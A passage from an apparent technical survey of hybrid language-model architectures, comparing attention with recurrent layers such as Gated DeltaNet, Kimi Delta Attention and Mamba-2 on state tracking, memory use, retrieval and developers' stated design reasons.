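The best evidence against swap tracking as the explanation comes from Li and Merrill, who repeated the analysis on two NVIDIA models, a Transformer and a hybrid of attention and Mamba-2. Each has about eight billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Like a Transformer, Mamba-2 with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also cites a proof that recurrent models with diagonal update matrices and no negative eigenvalues cannot go beyond the overwriting level, so they cannot even compute parity.

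All three patterns appeared again. The hybrid's lead was 0.010 nats larger on content words than on function words, or 0.0015 after adjustment. The lead was also larger on opening than on closing brackets in all seven kinds of text, although the difference was statistically clear in only four. It fell from 0.025 nats on single repeated tokens to 0.0004 on repeated sequences of 16 tokens. Recurrent layers can therefore produce these patterns even if they cannot follow swaps.

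NVIDIA reports the same training data for both models, which makes it less likely that the Olmo pattern comes from differences in data. But the models differ in their position encodings, normalisation and feed-forward networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate recurrence. It also doesn't rule out the explanation based on neighbouring tokens, because Mamba-2 layers contain a short convolution too.

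Shortening the context could help separate the remaining explanations. If the hybrid kept its lead on content words when both models were given only the previous 20 tokens, local mixing or stored knowledge would be more likely causes. If the lead appeared only with several pages of context, and mainly after a character or object had changed, the discourse hypothesis would have much better support.

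## What developers of large models build, and why

Many of the largest open-weight models now mix attention with recurrent layers. Most of their developers say they made this change to process long texts with fewer computing resources, not to improve state tracking. They have good reason to choose carefully, because a design that fails at full scale wastes an expensive training run.

Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed whether their closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol contain any recurrent layers. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, said in the Kimi announcement that K3 trails both.

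### Attention in about one layer out of four

In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team explains why Qwen3.8-Flash-Next combines recurrent layers with attention. Three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet (GDN) layers, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The fourth uses attention, because individual tokens are hard to retrieve exactly from a GDN layer's fixed-size memory. Late in training, the team makes this attention sparse, so each token attends only to selected blocks of the earlier text.

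Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) and 24 attention layers, according to its model card. KDA is a variant of GDN in which each row of the state matrix fades at its own rate. Moonshot calls KDA an efficient foundation for scaling and says that, combined with caching, it allows a competitive price. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts the model's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, but this figure includes the effects of all the changes, not just KDA.

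Other developers have adopted KDA. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing GDN with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. The Korean company Upstage uses KDA in the 250-billion-parameter model described in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) also lists Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, as an adopter.

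NVIDIA uses Mamba-2 instead. *Lost in Rounding* (2026) classes both Nemotron Nano v2 and Nemotron 3 Nano as Mamba-2 hybrids. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes the attention layers in the related Nemotron-H models as rarer and less regularly spaced than those in Qwen3.5 or Kimi Linear. NVIDIA calls the Nemotron-H models "accurate and efficient" in the title of its report. Mamba-2 has much the same limits as a Transformer, so a developer who wanted better tracking of swaps would have little reason to choose it.

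| Model | Layers with attention | Recurrent layers | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 1 in 4 | GDN | Lower cost on long texts |
| Kimi K3 | 24 of 93 | KDA | Efficient scaling and a competitive price |
| Solar Open 2 | 12 of 48 | KDA with negative eigenvalues | A million tokens at about a quarter of the cost |
| AliceAI 80B | 12 of 48 | KDA | Memory that does not grow with the text |
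| Nemotron-H | Fewer than 1 in 4 | Mamba-2 | Efficiency |

### How much memory recurrent layers save

For a text of about 32,000 tokens, a GDN layer needs about 1 mebibyte (MiB) of memory, while a full-attention layer needs 512 MiB, or 128 MiB with shared keys and values. Merrill and colleagues put one of Olmo 3's sliding-window layers at 16 MiB. A company that serves a model needs this memory for each conversation in progress.

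The next table applies these figures to a model with 32 layers, using the version of attention with shared keys and values.

| Design | 32,000 tokens | One million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 32 full-attention layers | 4.0 GiB | 128 GiB |
| 8 full-attention and 24 sliding-window layers | 1.4 GiB | 32.4 GiB |
| 8 full-attention and 24 GDN layers | 1.0 GiB | 32.0 GiB |

Both hybrids save about three quarters of the memory at a million tokens. They differ by only 1%, because the eight full-attention layers use nearly all of the remaining memory. Memory savings therefore explain why developers removed most of the full-attention layers, but not why they chose GDN over sliding windows.

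Kimi K3 saves more memory by storing a compressed vector for each token in its attention layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the total stored at 22.9 GiB for a million tokens. If all 93 layers used the same attention, they would need about 89 GiB.

Recurrent layers are also faster, but only on long inputs. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier work in which they become faster at about 8,000 tokens. Speed on long inputs matters more now that developers build agents, which accumulate long records of their own actions. Upstage designed Solar Open 2 for agent tasks and wanted a whole session to fit into one context.

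### The missing negative eigenvalues

Merrill and colleagues point out that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 all use GDN or a close relative without negative eigenvalues. They let GDN follow swaps, and enabling them only requires doubling one coefficient. If developers had chosen GDN to track state, they would probably have enabled negative eigenvalues.

As of August 2026, the Qwen team had still not added updates that can reverse a sign. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keeps the write strength β between 0 and 1, which makes such updates impossible.

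The evidence for Kimi K3 is less direct. Neither Moonshot's announcement nor the model card mentions negative eigenvalues. Siems and colleagues say they thought of extending the ranges of both KDA's gate and its write strength after reading the K3 report, so K3 probably doesn't extend both.

Solar Open 2 is the clear exception. Upstage enabled negative eigenvalues and gave state tracking as a reason, citing the proof that models without them cannot compute parity. It also argued that a state that can only fade or persist lets mistakes accumulate. Upstage considered this especially important because Solar Open 2 has no positional encodings, so its recurrent layers must keep track of word order.

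Upstage tested its changes on a model with 10 billion parameters and found that they slightly reduced the number of training tokens the model needed to reach a given loss.

| Change | Reduction in training tokens |
|---|---|
| Recurrent layers and no position codes | about 17% |
| A gate on the attention output | about 3% |
| Attention first in each group of four layers | about 1.5% |
| Negative eigenvalues | about 1% |

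Loss of speed probably isn't what deters other developers. Siems and colleagues extended KDA so that one update can rotate part of the state as well as reverse it, and kept 96 to 97% of the original speed. The extension made their models much better at following rearrangements of three and four objects in sequences longer than those in training, but it did not improve language modelling. At 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 15.78 with the extension and 15.73 without it. In hybrids it was 15.34 with and 15.04 without. This agrees with the ablation in *Olmo Hybrid*, where removing negative eigenvalues did no clear harm.

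The trained language models nevertheless used the wider range. Negative gate values appeared early in training, mostly in the first layers, and write strengths above 1 eventually appeared in every layer. Siems and colleagues do not know what function these values serve. Sign reversals could be useful for some purpose in text without lowering the average loss, or other weight settings could have the same effect.

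Developers do care about overwriting stored values, a simpler kind of state tracking that does not require negative eigenvalues. The Qwen team says GDN's advantage over simpler recurrent layers is that it can correct the value already stored under a key instead of adding another on top.

### Sliding windows as an alternative

Sliding windows save almost as much memory as GDN, so the case for GDN depends on the quality of its predictions. The Qwen team tested this with three models of 25 billion parameters. One used full attention in every layer, and the other two used it in one layer out of four, with either GDN or sliding windows of 128 tokens in the rest. The team trained all three on 400 billion tokens of short texts and 80 billion tokens of longer ones.

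| Model | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | MATH | EvalPlus (code) | MultiPL-E (code) | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 37.6 | 49.4 | 51.0 | 39.7 | 49.9 |
| Sliding-window hybrid | 40.7 | 45.5 | 52.1 | 41.9 | 51.2 |
| GDN hybrid | 42.8 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 47.5 | 53.8 |

The GDN hybrid beat the full-attention model on eight of the nine tests. However, the sliding-window hybrid achieved about a third of the GDN hybrid's average gain without any recurrent layers. The GDN hybrid also came last on one of the two code tests and first on the other. The Qwen team cautions that the comparison does not isolate the cause of each improvement. The sliding-window hybrid also used a very short window of 128 tokens, and the 4,096-token windows in Olmo 3 would make it a stronger rival.

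Sliding windows do much better against converted models, which developers make by replacing a trained Transformer's attention with linear recurrent layers and training it a little more. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) compared such models with the original Transformer, restricting its attention to the first four tokens and the 60 most recent ones. This restriction needs no training. The first four tokens matter because Transformers learn to place surplus attention there, and removing them ruins the output.

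The sliding window had the best average on knowledge and reasoning tests in 9 of 11 cases, but two of the nine are doubtful. In one, the only converted model had no average to compare. In the other, the sliding window's scores are identical to the original Transformer's on all six tests, which may be a copying error. Several other wins were by less than one point.

The differences were larger when the models had to write out solutions. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 75.6% with full attention and 0% with a 64-token window. With a 512-token window it scored 41.7%, while the better of two converted models scored 29.6%. On code, the same converted model scored higher than the windowed model, 45.1% to 39.6%.

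We can't conclude much about Qwen3.8 or Kimi K3 from these results. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues left out hybrids that keep some full attention, and they acknowledge that linear models may need training from scratch to show their advantages. Most of the converted models were trained on fewer than 20 billion tokens after conversion, far fewer than a developer uses to train a large model. The study is better evidence that converting a model with little further training doesn't produce a good recurrent model.

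### Retrieval without full attention

None of the models surveyed here relies on recurrent layers alone, since a fixed-size state limits recall. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) compares models with 1.3 billion parameters on six recall tests. The Transformer averaged 45.6%, GDN 34.7% and Mamba-2 28.6%. GDN almost matched the Transformer on TriviaQA, at 62.3% against 62.8%, but scored 27.3% against 65.7% on FDA, which requires extracting facts from documents.

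Keeping some attention largely solves this problem. In Siems and colleagues' experiments, a pure KDA model scored 30.4% on FDA, and a hybrid with attention in one of every four layers scored 64.8%.

Recurrent models can fail at retrieval even in short texts. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports tests in which a model must find a particular item in about 2,000 tokens. Recurrent and attention models both scored 99 or 100 on the easiest test. On the test that was hardest for recurrent models, the attention model scored between 89 and 99 across four setups, while KDA scored between 2 and 79 and GDN between 3 and 77. With all the paper's modifications, KDA scored between 18 and 100. Some of the weakness therefore comes from using the state poorly. Better methods could reduce that part, but the size of the state would still limit retrieval.

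### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax adopted recurrent layers early and then abandoned them. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a model in which seven of every eight layers use "lightning attention", a form of linear recurrence. Later that year the company returned to full attention for its next model, M2.

MiniMax said that its earlier hybrid matched full attention on standard benchmarks but showed clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. It also said that the software for efficient attention was less mature, that recurrent states are sensitive to low-precision storage, and that they complicate prefix caching, in which a provider saves its computation on the start of a prompt and reuses it.

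Both problems have since appeared elsewhere. *Lost in Rounding* attributes longer reasoning in hybrid models to storing the recurrent state in 16-bit numbers. Using 32-bit numbers doubles the memory for the state, which can halve the number of requests a server handles at once. Moonshot found that KDA made prefix caching harder and had to write new caching software. The effort was worthwhile because more than 90% of the input in coding work comes from the cache, and Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for cached input to K3, compared with $3.00 for new input.

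MiniMax's complaint about reasoning is the more serious one because better software would not fix it. But lightning attention is simpler than GDN and does not correct what it has stored, and MiniMax used it with half as much full attention as Qwen and Kimi do, so the failure of its design is weaker evidence against theirs. MiniMax has also kept looking for more efficient designs, and published *MiniMax Sparse Attention* in June 2026.

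### Cost, software and imitation

Kimi K3 has trillions of parameters, and three quarters of its layers are recurrent, which is good evidence that hybrids work at very large scale. It is much weaker evidence that recurrent layers track state better than attention, because their efficiency on long texts would justify using them even if they didn't.

The number of adopters also overstates the evidence, because copied designs are not independent tests. Upstage says it followed recent designs such as Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3, and most of these developers chose the same ratio of three recurrent layers to one attention layer. In the *Olmo Hybrid* ablations, ratios of one, three and seven gave very similar results, so the agreement is probably partly due to developers copying designs that already work, which is sensible when a training run is expensive.

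Developers' reasons for relying on attention are no clearer. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters that uses sparse attention to reduce the computation needed for long texts. Each token attends to only 2,048 positions, or 1.6% of a text of 128,000 tokens. The developers may have chosen attention because they doubted recurrent layers, or because most software and hardware already suits attention.
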